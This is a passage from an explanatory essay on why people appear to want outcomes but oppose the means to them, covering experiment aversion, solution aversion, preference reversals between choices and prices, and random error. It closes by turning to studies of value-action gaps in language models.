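Mažar (2023), in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, describes seven further studies with 5,200 participants. One repeated an original study exactly and found the same dislike of experiments. According to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, the other six changed the wording, offered more ways to answer and included people from several Western countries, and did not find a general dislike. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, point out that these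 studies changed many things at once, so nobody can tell which change mattered. They add that the dislike did appear on some measures, and that participants may have stopped paying attention because they had to read long descriptions and rate several hospitals in six ways.

Another set of surveys, from August 2020 to February 2021, suggests that people's reactions depend partly on what the experiment is about. Vogt, Heck and colleagues, in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, questioned 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 members of the public about medical and public health experiments. Depending on the story, 28% to 57% rated the experiment below both alternatives, and 6% to 35% rated it above both. On average, people showed no clear dislike of trials of new COVID-19 drugs and vaccines. This makes sense if some people usually object because they assume doctors already know the best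 treatment, which nobody could assume about a new disease. On average, people also did not mind an experiment on how to reopen schools, but the explanation for that is less obvious.

### Whether a moral limit is inconsistent

Most people would not let a surgeon kill one healthy patient to save five others with his organs, and nobody thinks this means they don't care about the five. People who oppose paying for kidneys, however great the benefit, may see buying a kidney the same way. They want more transplants, but only if the donors give their kidneys freely.

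This defence works less well for the imaginary vaccine. A surgeon wrongs one patient by killing him to save five others, whereas the vaccine and the flu threaten the same child. Although a parent might object that she would have killed the child herself if the vaccine went wrong, it is hard to see why the child should bear a higher risk of death so that she can avoid being the cause.

Someone with a moral limit may reasonably ignore how many people would benefit from crossing it. If it is wrong to buy a kidney, a longer waiting list does not make it right. Ignoring how many victims there would be is harder to justify, since harm is often the reason for the limit. A person who opposes a dam because it would wipe out one species of fish should be more opposed to a dam that would wipe out twenty.

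Psychologists have reported that people with protected values pay less attention to quantities than other people do. However, *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* compared two ways of measuring people's preferences and found this insensitivity with only one of them, so some of it may come from how the question is asked.

People may also stop applying a moral limit when the question changes. Bartels (2008) found that when people judged decisions to cause harm one at a time, their approval depended partly on whether they endorsed moral rules. When they judged two choices together, their approval depended on the total harm, regardless of whether the decision maker caused or allowed it. Someone who really holds a rule against causing harm should not drop it just because they are shown a second option. But people may learn something by comparing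 the options. In that case their second answer corrects their first, and they are inconsistent only if they keep giving both.

Strong convictions seem steadier. In *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, participants chose between acting and not acting on environmental problems, with the same outcomes described in either positive or negative terms. The wording swayed people with few protected values but not people with strong ones. Those with protected values also tended to prefer acting, apparently because they felt a duty to protect the environment. Objections to kidney payments were fairly steady too. Answering the moral questions first raised the share who opposed payment every time from 19% to only 23%.

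The objections to experiments are harder to defend, because some of the drawbacks people complained about were present whichever option the doctor chose. An objector could say that a doctor who prescribes the same drug to everyone is only trying to help them, while a doctor who runs a trial is also using them to learn something. That is a real moral difference, and it could explain the remarks about guinea pigs. It might even explain why people asked for consent only in the experiment, if they think research requires more consent than treatment. But the objector would then have to accept that a hospital needs consent to test a treatment on half its patients, but not to give the same untested treatment to all of them.

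## Solution aversion, or doubting a problem because of its remedy

Someone who dislikes carbon taxes can still want to stop climate change, and say that a tax costs too much, would not work or is unfair. She can also decide that climate change is not much of a problem, and then she no longer needs a reason to oppose the tax. *Solution aversion* means doubting that a problem is real or serious because one dislikes the proposed solution. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, used the idea to explain part of the difference between American Republicans and Democrats in their views of climate science. (This is Troy Campbell, a different person from the Donald Campbell who proposed pseudo-inconsistency.)

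Suppose a carbon tax has an expected benefit of 30 to a voter and drawbacks of 20, so opposing it is inconsistent under the support rule. If she decides that warming will do only half as much damage, the expected benefit falls to 15 and opposing the tax becomes consistent. But her new belief is badly founded, because she has learned nothing about the climate and her dislike of the tax is not evidence about warming.

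Polls about means-ends gaps will miss people like her, because they no longer say they want the outcome, or they want it less. Solution aversion cannot explain most of the opposition to New York's toll, since 90% of voters called traffic a serious problem. It applies at most to the other 10%, and perhaps to some people who said "somewhat serious" but would otherwise have said "very serious".

*Solution Aversion* (Campbell, 2018) extends the idea to inequality and to people who deny their own health or money troubles. For example, a white voter who sees preferential hiring as the remedy for discrimination would have a motive to doubt that discrimination is common.

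### Telling solution aversion from other opposition

What sets solution aversion apart is that a person's belief in the problem should change when somebody proposes a different remedy.

| Why she opposes a carbon tax | Does she think climate change is serious? | What happens to that belief if someone proposes a remedy she likes? |
|---|---|---|
| It costs too much, or she thinks it wrong | Yes | Nothing |
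| She doubts that it would reduce emissions | Yes | Nothing |
| She has read the science and is not convinced | No | Nothing |
| Solution aversion | No | She takes climate change more seriously |

An ordinary survey can't distinguish between the people in the last two rows, since both doubt the problem and oppose the tax. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) describe a 2014 study in which 1,056 Americans rated their belief in climate change and their support for a carbon-pricing policy, both from −3 to 3. Each extra point of belief went with 0.69 extra points of support among Republicans and 0.50 among Democrats. The researchers point out that opposition to the policy may have lowered belief, rather than low belief leading to opposition. Their measure of belief also included the statement that cutting emissions would reduce climate change, so someone who doubted only the remedy would have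 scored lower on belief.

Many of the respondents believed in climate change but were unenthusiastic about carbon pricing. Solution aversion doesn't explain their attitude, because they didn't doubt the problem.

### Warming, air pollution and break-ins

Campbell and Kay ran three experiments and one correlational study. The experiments had samples of 120 to 188 people, according to Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions*.

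In the climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees Fahrenheit in the 21st century. They then evaluated one of two policies to deal with the warming. One emphasised government regulation, such as a carbon tax, and the other emphasised the free market, with innovations in green technology. Only 22% of Republicans who read about regulation believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement said, compared with 55% of those who read about the free market. Democrats' beliefs did not depend on which policy they read about.

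Other accounts of the experiment give different numbers. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports 17% and 64% in *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (Bangor Daily News, 2014), but his figures are for agreement with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which seems to be a different measure.

The air-pollution experiment used only Republicans, who read warnings from the American Lung Association. According to Sunstein, people with unusually strong free-market beliefs were especially likely to accept the warnings when the proposed policies suited those beliefs. Because everyone belonged to the same party, the result is harder to attribute to simple party loyalty. However, the researchers could not assign free-market beliefs at random, and people who hold them strongly may also trust health charities more or less than other Republicans do.

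Campbell and Kay used crime to test whether people on the left do the same thing. Participants read about violent home break-ins and a proposal for either tighter or looser gun laws. Those who favoured gun control were more likely to play down the number of break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser laws. This is evidence against the view that conservatives are simply more hostile to science or more frightened of problems in general. Kay said that the solutions to some problems happen to threaten one group more than another.

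### From the answers to a motive

To get from these answers to solution aversion in everyday politics takes several steps. For the climate experiment, they are roughly as follows:

1. Republicans who read about regulation were less likely to accept the warming estimate than Republicans who read about the free market.
2. Both groups read the same estimate, so the proposed remedy made the difference.
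3. Republicans tend to dislike regulation and like free markets, so it was their dislike of the remedy that mattered.
4. Most of the climate policies that people hear about involve regulation or taxes, so the same dislike accounts for some of the doubt about climate science outside the experiment.

The samples are small, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. If the climate experiment had 120 participants, half of them Republicans, about 30 Republicans read each version. The gap of 33 percentage points would then have a 95% confidence interval from about 10 to 56 points. Small studies also tend to get published when their results are striking, so 33 is more likely to be too high than too low. The result for Democrats is no more precise, and a real difference of 10 points among them could easily have gone unnoticed. Campbell and Kay said that larger samples would give a clearer picture.

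The third step is harder to defend, because readers can learn something from a remedy. Sunstein compares solution aversion to a patient who asks for a second opinion when the doctor orders a year of gruelling treatment, but who would have taken a pill without question. The patient's request is sensible. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that she has the disease, and that it would do her 100 units of harm if she has it and leaves it untreated. Treatment would then prevent 70 units of harm on average. If the pill does 1 unit of harm, she should take it even if the chance is only 2%, so a second opinion would probably not change her decision. If the gruelling treatment does 60 units of harm, a second opinion that lowered the chance to 50% would change it. Until she hears that opinion, though, she should go on thinking that the chance is 70%.

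With solution aversion, her estimate would drop to, say, 40% as soon as she heard about the treatment. Researchers may find it hard to tell these cases apart, since a person who says she doesn't believe a claim may mean only that she wants more evidence before paying for a remedy.

A drastic remedy might also be evidence about the problem. Doctors usually keep harsh treatments for serious diseases, so a call for heavy regulation ought to make warming seem worse, if anything. However, the climate question was about the future. Readers could accept all the science and still predict less warming after reading about regulation if they thought it would cut emissions more than new technology would. I would expect more Democrats than Republicans to think this way, but the Democrats' answers did not differ between the two remedies.

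The remedy may also reveal something about the writer. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that break-ins are common or rare in her area. An honest writer would report that they are common 90% of the time if that is true, and 10% of the time if it isn't. A campaigner for looser gun laws would report that they are common either way. If the reader is sure the writer is honest, the report should raise her estimate from 50% to 90%. If the call for looser gun laws makes her think there is an even chance that the writer is a campaigner, her estimate should be

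0.95 / (0.95 + 0.55) ≈ 63%

where 0.95 is the probability of such a report if break-ins are common and 0.55 is the probability if they are rare. Her belief is much weaker than it would have been without the proposal, but a neutral reader with the same suspicion would reach the same figure. This explanation fits the climate experiment less well if, as Sunstein reports, both versions credited the warming estimate to the IPCC. Readers would have to distrust whoever had put the estimate next to a tax.

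Problems of this kind affect much of the research on political bias. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the standard experiments often cannot support conclusions about motives. Researchers can randomly assign the remedy people read about, but Republicans and Democrats already differ in what they believe, whom they trust and what they would like to be true.

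A remedy can also remind people of a political party. A text calling for regulation, for example, may well sound as if a Democrat wrote it. In the 2014 study that Van Boven and colleagues describe, 39% of Republicans opposed carbon pricing when they read that Democratic politicians had proposed it, but 21% did when Republican politicians had. Among Democrats, opposition was 7% when their own party proposed the policy and 16% when the other party did. These figures measure support for a policy, so they don't show that party labels change beliefs about the climate.

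Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization*, ran a larger experiment with 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England. Learning that geoengineering, meaning deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, could supplement limits on emissions reduced the disagreement over climate science between people with different cultural outlooks. This supports the claim that remedies affect beliefs about the problem, but it is weaker support for solution aversion in particular, because disagreement can shrink when believers become less sure as well as when sceptics become less sceptical.

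### A scientist who recommends a remedy

People who reject a warning because of its remedy might also think less of the scientist who gives it. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) tested this with 2,453 American adults. Each person read an extract from a newspaper opinion piece by a fictional scientist about the dangers of flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. In one version, the scientist only described the danger. In the others, he also recommended either a mild law or a more controversial one. Readers then rated his expertise, honesty and concern for society, which the researchers averaged into a credibility score from 1 to 8.

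The table gives the change in his credibility compared with the version that had no recommendation. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Topic | Mild law | Controversial law |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 (signs about hand washing) | −0.38* (compulsory flu shots) |
| Severe weather | +0.28* (weather alerts) | +0.26* (limits on coastal development) |
| Climate change | +0.29* (tax rebates for solar panels) | +0.01 (regulation) |
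| Marijuana | −0.05 (warning labels) | +0.17 (limits on medicinal use) |

Wilson lost credibility only when he recommended compulsory flu shots. Beall and colleagues suggest this is because a compulsory injection affects everybody, whereas few people own land on the coast. Readers of the compulsory-shot version also thought he was more influenced by his political views and less interested in informing the public. The unwelcome remedy may have made them suspicious of him, but they may instead have rejected his advice first and then looked for a bad motive.

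If Beall and colleagues had compared the two climate laws only with each other, regulation would have seemed to lower Wilson's score by 0.28 points. The version without a recommendation shows that the rebates raised his score and regulation did not lower it. Similarly, the gap between 22% and 55% in Campbell and Kay's study could have arisen because green technology made Republicans more willing to accept the warming estimate, rather than because regulation made them less willing. A defender of solution aversion could answer that Republicans think of regulation whenever they hear about climate change, so even those who read about no remedy have an unwelcome one in mind.

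The experiment is only an indirect test, because a reader can think well of Wilson and still doubt the danger. It also averaged over people who liked each law and people who disliked it. Beall and colleagues found few signs that political ideology made a difference, but with only about 200 readers per version, they could have missed a moderate effect among conservatives.

### Ten climate messages in one experiment

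*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, January 2026) was a much larger test that compared the ten most-cited strategies for persuading Americans about climate change. A journal accepts the plan for a registered report before the results are known, so it can't later reject the study for finding little.

The researchers began with five replication studies of three highly cited strategies, with 3,216 participants in all, and found only limited evidence that these persuaded anyone. They then tested all ten strategies on 13,544 people. Six of the messages changed more than one of the attitudes they had planned to measure, by 1 to 4 percentage points. Reinhart and Pobis (2026) report in *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* that messages about the scientific consensus, which don't propose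 a remedy, did most to strengthen the belief that the world has warmed over the past century.

Voelkel and colleagues also found that the messages worked about equally well on Republicans and Democrats. They see this as evidence against theories that a message should work best on the group it is aimed at. Campbell and Kay's is one such theory, since it implies that free-market remedies should mainly persuade people who dislike regulation.

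Campbell and Kay both co-authored the megastudy, so their free-market message was probably among the ten, though this isn't certain. If it was, its effect must have been far smaller than the original experiment suggests. If 40% of the participants were Republicans, and the message raised their belief by 33 points and nobody else's, the average would have risen by 0.4 × 33 ≈ 13 points. That is about three times the largest effect that Voelkel and colleagues report, and the effect would have differed sharply between the parties.

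Even then, a small effect would count more against the claim that solution aversion explains much of Republicans' doubt than against solution aversion itself. Comparing a free-market message with no message tests whether a welcome remedy raises belief, but testing whether an unwelcome one lowers it would require another group that read about regulation. A large effect would also have been hard to interpret, because the most persuasive messages changed several beliefs and feelings that might explain their success, and the researchers could not tell which had mattered.

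None of the ten messages increased donations to environmental causes. Donating is harder than agreeing with a statement, so people may have become slightly more concerned about the climate, but not concerned enough to give money.

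## Preference reversals and the way a question is asked

Someone can appear to want an outcome but oppose the means to it because a researcher asked about the two in different ways. An *elicitation* is a procedure for finding out a preference, such as asking for a rating, a choice or a price. A *preference reversal* occurs when a person's preference between two options switches with the elicitation. The classic experiments use gambles. Participants know the odds and hardly any have a moral objection, so most of the ordinary reasons for giving conflicting answers are absent.

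### Choosing one bet and asking more for the other

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had 173 male students choose between two imaginary bets in each of six pairs. One of the pairs was:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance to win $4 | 1% chance to lose $1 | 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = $3.95 |
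| Long shot | 33% chance to win $16 | 67% chance to lose $2 | 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = $3.94 |

A bet's expected value is the average gain per play over many plays. Since the two bets have almost equal expected values, a student could reasonably prefer the safe bet if he disliked risk or the long shot if he enjoyed it.

About an hour later, the students imagined that they owned a ticket to play each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. A student who would rather play the safe bet should ask at least as much for that ticket as for the other. Over all six pairs, the answers were:

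| | Asked more for the safe bet | Asked more for the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

The students chose the safe bet over the long shot about half the time, but set a higher selling price for it only 12% of the time. Of the students, 127 (73%) set a higher price for the long shot every time they chose the safe bet.

The students also rated how strongly they preferred the bet they chose, from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). The average was 2.9, and it was no lower when they went on to reverse, so the reversals probably weren't due to indifference between the bets.

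Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually not far enough. The safe bet's $4 prize is already close to its expected value, but the long shot's prize is $16, and the students priced long shots an average of $3.56 above their expected value. A choice has no obvious starting point, so people can compare the two bets' odds and losses directly. One student explained that he had looked at the odds when choosing but at the size of the prize when pricing, which gave him "two different perspectives on the problem".

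Another experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, fits this account well. The more a long shot could lose compared with the safe bet, the more often students chose the safe bet (a correlation of 0.82 across pairs), but the possible losses did not affect the prices. The relative size of the possible winnings affected the prices but not the choices.

The students in that experiment named the most they would pay to play a bet, instead of the least they would sell it for. They overpriced the long shots much less, and reversals were less common.

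### Real money and sceptical economists

In their last experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic had 14 students play the bets for money on a roulette wheel. Each student made every choice and set every price three times, and the researchers reminded him of his earlier answers before the final round. Eleven students still reversed at least once. The researchers interviewed all eleven and tried to talk them out of reversing.

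Lichtenstein and Slovic published part of one interview, with a student who had chosen the safe bet all three times but whose final prices were 550 points for the long shot and 400 for the safe bet. Someone with these preferences is open to what economists call a *money pump*:

1. He buys the long shot from the experimenter for 550 points, which is what he says it is worth.
2. He swaps it for the safe bet, which he says he would rather play.
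3. He sells the safe bet back to the experimenter for 400 points.

He has lost 150 points and owns neither bet, and his answers imply that he should be willing to start again. Six of the eleven students changed an answer after a little persuasion, and another three did so only after the researchers explained the money pump. The other two refused, insisting that their answers were how they really felt.

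The students had some excuse, because they had named selling prices, and people usually ask more for a bet they own than they would pay to get it. A student might therefore refuse to buy the long shot for 550 points, and the money pump could not begin. This weakens the money pump as a threat, but it does not explain why he asked more for the bet he liked less.

The result threatened economists' theories, which assume that a person's preferences are the same however one measures them. In 1979 David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit it. They listed thirteen possible explanations, including weak incentives, confusion, and students' suspicion of experimenters who were psychologists, and designed their experiments to rule out as many as they could. Some students played for real money and others received a flat fee. When students on the flat fee chose the safe bet, they put a higher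 price on the long shot 56% of the time. Among those playing for money, the figure was 70%. Carelessness over imaginary bets cannot explain this, and Grether and Plott conceded that their experiments had not removed the effect.

Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found that customers of a Las Vegas casino showed the same pattern as students, for losing bets as well as winning ones. Reversals also occur when the bets differ in average value. Yukalov and Sornette (2015), in *Preference reversal in quantum decision theory*, analyse a pair in which 71% of people chose an 8 in 9 chance of winning 4 over a 1 in 9 chance of winning 40, but 67% put a higher price on the second bet, which is worth more on average. At least 38% of people must therefore have chosen the first bet but priced the second higher.

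### Saving lives and naming a price

Public policies, unlike bets, have ends and means in the ordinary sense. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), Tversky, Sattath and Slovic asked people about two road-safety programmes for Israel, where about 600 people a year were dying in traffic accidents.

| | Deaths per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Programme X | 500 | $55 million |
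| Programme Y | 570 | $12 million |

Programme X prevents 70 more deaths than Programme Y and costs $43 million more, or about $614,000 for each extra life saved. When people had to choose between the two, 67% chose X.

Other people saw the same table without the cost of Programme X, and filled in the cost that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Psychologists call this *matching*. Someone who writes $40 million thinks X at $40 million is as good as Y, so she should think X at $55 million is worse than Y. Only 4% of people named a cost of $55 million or more. If the two groups were alike, at least 63% of people would both choose X and name a cost that implies they prefer Y.

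Under the support rule, people's answers to the two questions imply different values for the same outcome. A person who chooses X acts as if preventing a death is worth at least $614,000. A person who writes $40 million values it at ($40 million − $12 million)/70, or $400,000. Whether the programme's benefit exceeds its cost, by a person's own valuation, therefore depends on which question the researcher uses to measure that valuation.

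The *prominence effect* is people's tendency to favour the option that is better on the most important attribute more often when they choose than when they match. Most people think lives matter more than money, and this is reason enough to choose the option that saves more lives if they don't ask how much more lives matter. A person can also easily defend that choice to herself and others. In matching, she has to decide how many dollars a life is worth, so she gives the cost more attention.

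The effect also appears outside matching tasks. In *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, people also favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute when they judged how strongly they preferred it, but less so when they valued it in money, with ratings in between. Surveys on public policy mostly use choices and ratings, so they should make people look more devoted to the most important goal than questions about money would.

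In *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, Persson tested members of the Swedish public and an international group of experts in setting health-care priorities. Acting as policy makers, participants first matched pairs of treatments so that one was better for health, the other was cheaper, and they judged the two equally good. They then chose one treatment from each pair. If they had been indifferent, they could have split their choices in any proportion, but the public chose the one that was better for health 92% of the time and the experts 84%.

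These figures are weaker evidence of a mistake than they seem. When two options are equally good, any small consideration can break the tie, and an obvious one here is which treatment is better for the patient. Choosing the healthier treatment every time would then be reasonable. The road-safety study is harder to explain this way, because most people who did the matching thought X was worth less than $55 million, so they had no tie to break. A version of the health-care study could test whether tie-breaking explains the choices by raising the price of the healthier treatment slightly above the matched cost and seeing whether people still chose it.

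Persson suggests that the prominence effect helps explain why health services neglect other ways they could have spent their money. That seems plausible, since people choosing between two treatments for one group of patients are told about those patients but not about the people who would have benefited from the savings on the cheaper treatment.

### Near and distant choices

The timing of a choice might also affect how people weigh an end against the means to it. Liberman and Trope (1998), in *The Role of Feasibility and Desirability Considerations in Near and Distant Future*, proposed that people think about the distant future more abstractly. If so, they should care more about an outcome's desirability when it is far off and more about its feasibility when it is close. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, give the example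 of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks about celebrating the couple's love, but the day before, she thinks about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel.

In one of the five studies in Liberman and Trope's 1998 paper, students chose real coursework assignments that varied in how interesting and difficult they were. Students choosing for the distant future gave more weight to interest, and those choosing for the near future gave more weight to difficulty.

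If people generally choose this way, pollsters will find more support for an end that is decades away than for a means that starts next month. A voter asked about zero emissions in 2050 would think mainly about how good that would be, but if asked about a fuel tax due in January, she would think about the cost of her drive to work. She might support the same tax if it started in ten years.

The students may also have been thinking about their schedules. Someone who is busy this week but expects to be free in two months can sensibly take the easy assignment now and the hard one later. If she turns out to be busy then too, she has misjudged her schedule rather than changed her preferences.

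The theory has done poorly in the largest attempt to replicate it. Calderon and colleagues coordinated 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions, and the laboratories tested 11,775 people. To test the effect of distance in time, they repeated the first study in the 1998 paper with 2,941 people. Participants read a list of actions and chose between two descriptions of each, one about how a person does it and one about why. For example, locking a door could be described as putting a key in the lock or as securing the house. If the theory is right, people who imagine the actions in the distant future should choose more of the descriptions about why.

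In the original study, people thinking about the distant future scored 0.92 standard deviations higher than people thinking about the near future. In the replication the difference was 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval from just above 0 to 0.16. If scores follow a normal distribution, a random person from the distant-future group would score higher than a random person from the near-future group 74% of the time in the original study and 52% of the time in the replication, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

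Supporters of the theory dispute this. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary on the replication, objects that many participants were inattentive or were not reading in their native language, and that some translations changed the meaning of the materials. Its reanalysis of some of the data and its new study both found an effect of distance in time. *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?* reports another large experiment, with a preregistered plan, that compared thinking about the next day with thinking about a day one year later. It found a difference of 0.28 standard deviations, or 58% on the same measure.

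There may well be an effect, then, but it is probably much smaller than the original one. Calderon and colleagues also mention that Maier and colleagues reanalysed earlier studies, correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and estimated that the average effect of distance on abstraction was near zero.

None of these experiments repeated the choice of assignments, the result that bears on ends and means. Calderon and colleagues looked only for studies of how abstractly people think, and so excluded those in which people weighed feasibility against desirability. FORRT's *The role of feasibility and desirability considerations in near and distant future*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat any part of the 1998 paper. Students may prefer interesting work when the deadline is far away, but if distance hardly changes how abstractly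 people think, Liberman and Trope's explanation for that preference is doubtful.

### Different weights or hard comparisons

The evidence for reversals between choices and prices is much stronger, and researchers disagree mainly about why they happen. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic argue that the weight people give an attribute depends on the task. When the answer has to be in dollars, people give more weight to attributes already in dollars, such as the prize in a bet or the cost of a programme. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found that this did not fit their data well, and argued that people instead switch to a different rule for combining odds and prizes. Either way, how the question is asked affects the preference people report, and possibly the one they form.

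A newer explanation is that preferences stay fixed and reversals happen because options are hard to compare. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, assume that people know roughly how good each option is but make some error when comparing them. Comparing two options is easy if they are similar or if one is better in every respect, and hard if one is much better in one respect and much worse in another.

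People who choose from a list of prices also tend towards the middle of the list when they find the comparison hard. The safe bet is almost the same thing as a sure $4, so people can price it accurately. The long shot is nothing like a sure payment. Suppose someone thinks it is worth $3.94, but is unsure of this and sees a list of prices from $0 to $16. If she gives 70% of the weight to her own estimate and 30% to the middle of the list, her price will be

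0.7 × 3.94 + 0.3 × 8 ≈ $5.16

which is well above her price of about $3.95 for the safe bet. When she chooses between the two bets directly, there is no list to pull her answer up. She may make mistakes, but they are no more likely to favour one bet than the other.

On this theory, changing the units of the answer should remove the reversals. Shubatt and Yang had people value each bet by naming an equally good chance of winning a fixed prize, instead of an amount of money. The reversals disappeared on average. The same happened with delayed payments when people stated values as lengths of time instead of prices.

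These results do not rule out the older explanation, though. If people give extra weight to whatever is in the same units as the answer, answering in probabilities should make them pay more attention to the odds, which would also favour the safe bet. Shubatt and Yang's better evidence comes from choices that people faced more than once. People were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict their earlier choice when the comparison was hardest than when it was easiest. A theory about weights alone doesn't predict that. However, Lichtenstein and Slovic's students wrote down prices without seeing a list, so Shubatt and Yang's theory applies to them only if we assume they had some range of prices in mind.

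### Random error

Lichtenstein and Slovic rejected the idea that many reversals are just mistakes, because one kind of reversal was about fourteen times as common as the other. They assumed that the two bets were equally popular, which gave their simple model of error its best fit to the data. Under that assumption, random mistakes should produce equal numbers of both kinds.

But random mistakes can produce more reversals in one direction than the other if one bet is more popular and people make more mistakes in one task than in the other. Suppose that 88% of the students really preferred the long shot and the rest preferred the safe bet, that every student's prices matched their preference, and that they all chose between the bets by tossing a coin. They would choose the safe bet but ask more for the long shot 0.88 × 0.5 = 44% of the time, and choose the long shot but ask more for the safe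 bet 0.12 × 0.5 = 6% of the time. The real figures were 42.5% and 3.1%.

In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) work out what results stable preferences and random error could produce. In most of the 323 earlier experiments they collected, more people chose the safer option than valued it above the riskier one. Researchers had usually taken this pattern as proof that preferences depend on the task, but O'Donoghue and colleagues could statistically rule out stable preferences in only 20% of the experiments.

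The other 80% are weak evidence for stable preferences because the test is so lenient. Even on the researchers' strictest assumptions, half of all possible combinations of the two percentages are compatible with stable preferences. Making the numbers fit can require assuming that students chose by tossing coins, as in the example. Real students evidently did not, since they said that their preferences were fairly strong and their choices closely followed the size of the possible losses.

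O'Donoghue and colleagues then used more detailed data from experiments in which the same people both made choices and stated values. They divided the data into 84 groups and rejected the hypothesis of stable preferences in about 80% of them. Their test also assumed that preferences and errors follow normal distributions, so that assumption could be wrong instead.

In roughly half of the groups, people played safer when choosing, as the classic experiments would suggest, but in the other half they played safer when stating values. They tended to be more cautious when choosing if the alternative to a sure payment had two possible results, and when stating values if it had three. So reversals seem to be real, but researchers can't assume they can predict their direction.

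Random error has more trouble with the road-safety programmes. Suppose that everyone has a stable preference and reports it correctly more often than not, whether choosing or matching:

1. At least half of those who really prefer Programme X would reveal this in matching. Only 4% of all answers favoured X, so at most 8% of people really prefer it.
2. The remaining 92% really prefer Y, so fewer than half of them would choose X by mistake.
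3. At most 8% + 46% = 54% of people would therefore choose X.

In fact, 67% did. Chance differences between the two groups could account for part of the excess, but 54% already assumes the extreme case that everyone who prefers Y chooses almost at random. So how people answered must have depended on the task.

### Gaps that the questions create

The two road-safety questions covered the same deaths and costs, so the whole difference of 63 percentage points came from asking one group to make a choice and the other to give an amount. A researcher could easily misreport the answers as a means-ends gap, in which two thirds of people want the programme that saves more lives but 4% think it is worth the money.

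Surveys often ask about ends and means in different formats. The question about the end is usually whether something is important or whether the respondent would like it, while the question about the means often includes a price. For example, when Andre and colleagues asked people whether they would give 1% of their income to fight global warming, the question introduced a real cost but also got people to think in terms of money. This may have led them to give the cost more weight than they would when choosing between two climate plans. The survey can't separate the effect of this framing from the effect of the cost itself.

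Question format is less of a problem for other findings. Elias and colleagues asked the same kind of question five times and changed only the number of kidney transplants, so a change of format can't explain why some people switched to supporting payment. In Douenne and Fabre's experiments on the French carbon tax, groups that received different information answered the same questions about the tax. The format may have raised or lowered everyone's support, but it can't explain the difference between the groups.

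To check whether question format explains a gap between support for an end and support for the means, researchers can ask about both in the same format, or assign formats at random and see whether the gap remains. The same checks are useful for language models, whose answers also vary with the format of a question. If people support a policy when they choose between two plans but reject it when they see a price, neither answer is automatically the true one. Their choice may better predict how they would vote in a referendum between the plans, while their response to the price may better predict what they would pay voluntarily.

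Random error can also create a gap, even when the formats match. Suppose that 90% of people favour both a goal and a means to it, and the other 10% oppose both, so nobody has a gap. The goal is easy to judge, and people give the wrong answer 2% of the time. The means is complicated, and they give the wrong answer 20% of the time. The share who seem to want the goal but oppose the means is then

0.9 × 0.98 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.8 ≈ 18%

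and only about 3% seem to oppose the goal but favour the means. The lopsided result looks like a real conflict between ends and means, but it arises only because the second question is harder. If the researchers ask about the means again a month later, and people's mistakes on the two occasions are independent, the share who want the goal and oppose the means both times falls to about 4%.

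## Gaps between stated values and choices in language models

Researchers can check for conflicting answers more easily in language models than in people, because a model can answer the same question hundreds of times, each time in a new conversation with no record of its earlier answers. Most researchers have looked for a *value-action gap*, a mismatch between stated values and choices in concrete situations. Others have offered models a favoured outcome as a reward and measured how well they work for it, or checked whether models also favour the steps that lead to it.

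In most of this research, both the value and the choice are written answers. A model that chooses to donate $100 in an imaginary scenario gives up nothing, so comparing its values with its choices is a bit like sending LaPiere's innkeepers a second letter instead of visiting them. Reluctance to make a personal sacrifice, the most obvious reason for a gap in people, can therefore hardly explain one in a model, though the model may still consider what the person it is advising would lose.

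### Agreeing with a value and picking an action

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) tested seven models on 56 values, such as loyalty and social power, in 132 settings. Each setting combined one of 12 countries with one of 11 topics, for example work in India. In one task, each model rated how far it agreed with a value in a given setting. In the other, it chose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. The two answers conflicted in 14% of the 7,392 comparisons for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-3.5-turbo, with the other five models in between.

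Shen and colleagues nevertheless call the misalignment substantial, because they rely on a stricter score that leaves out the cases in which a model agreed with the value both times:

F1 = 2 × both disagree / (2 × both disagree + mismatches)

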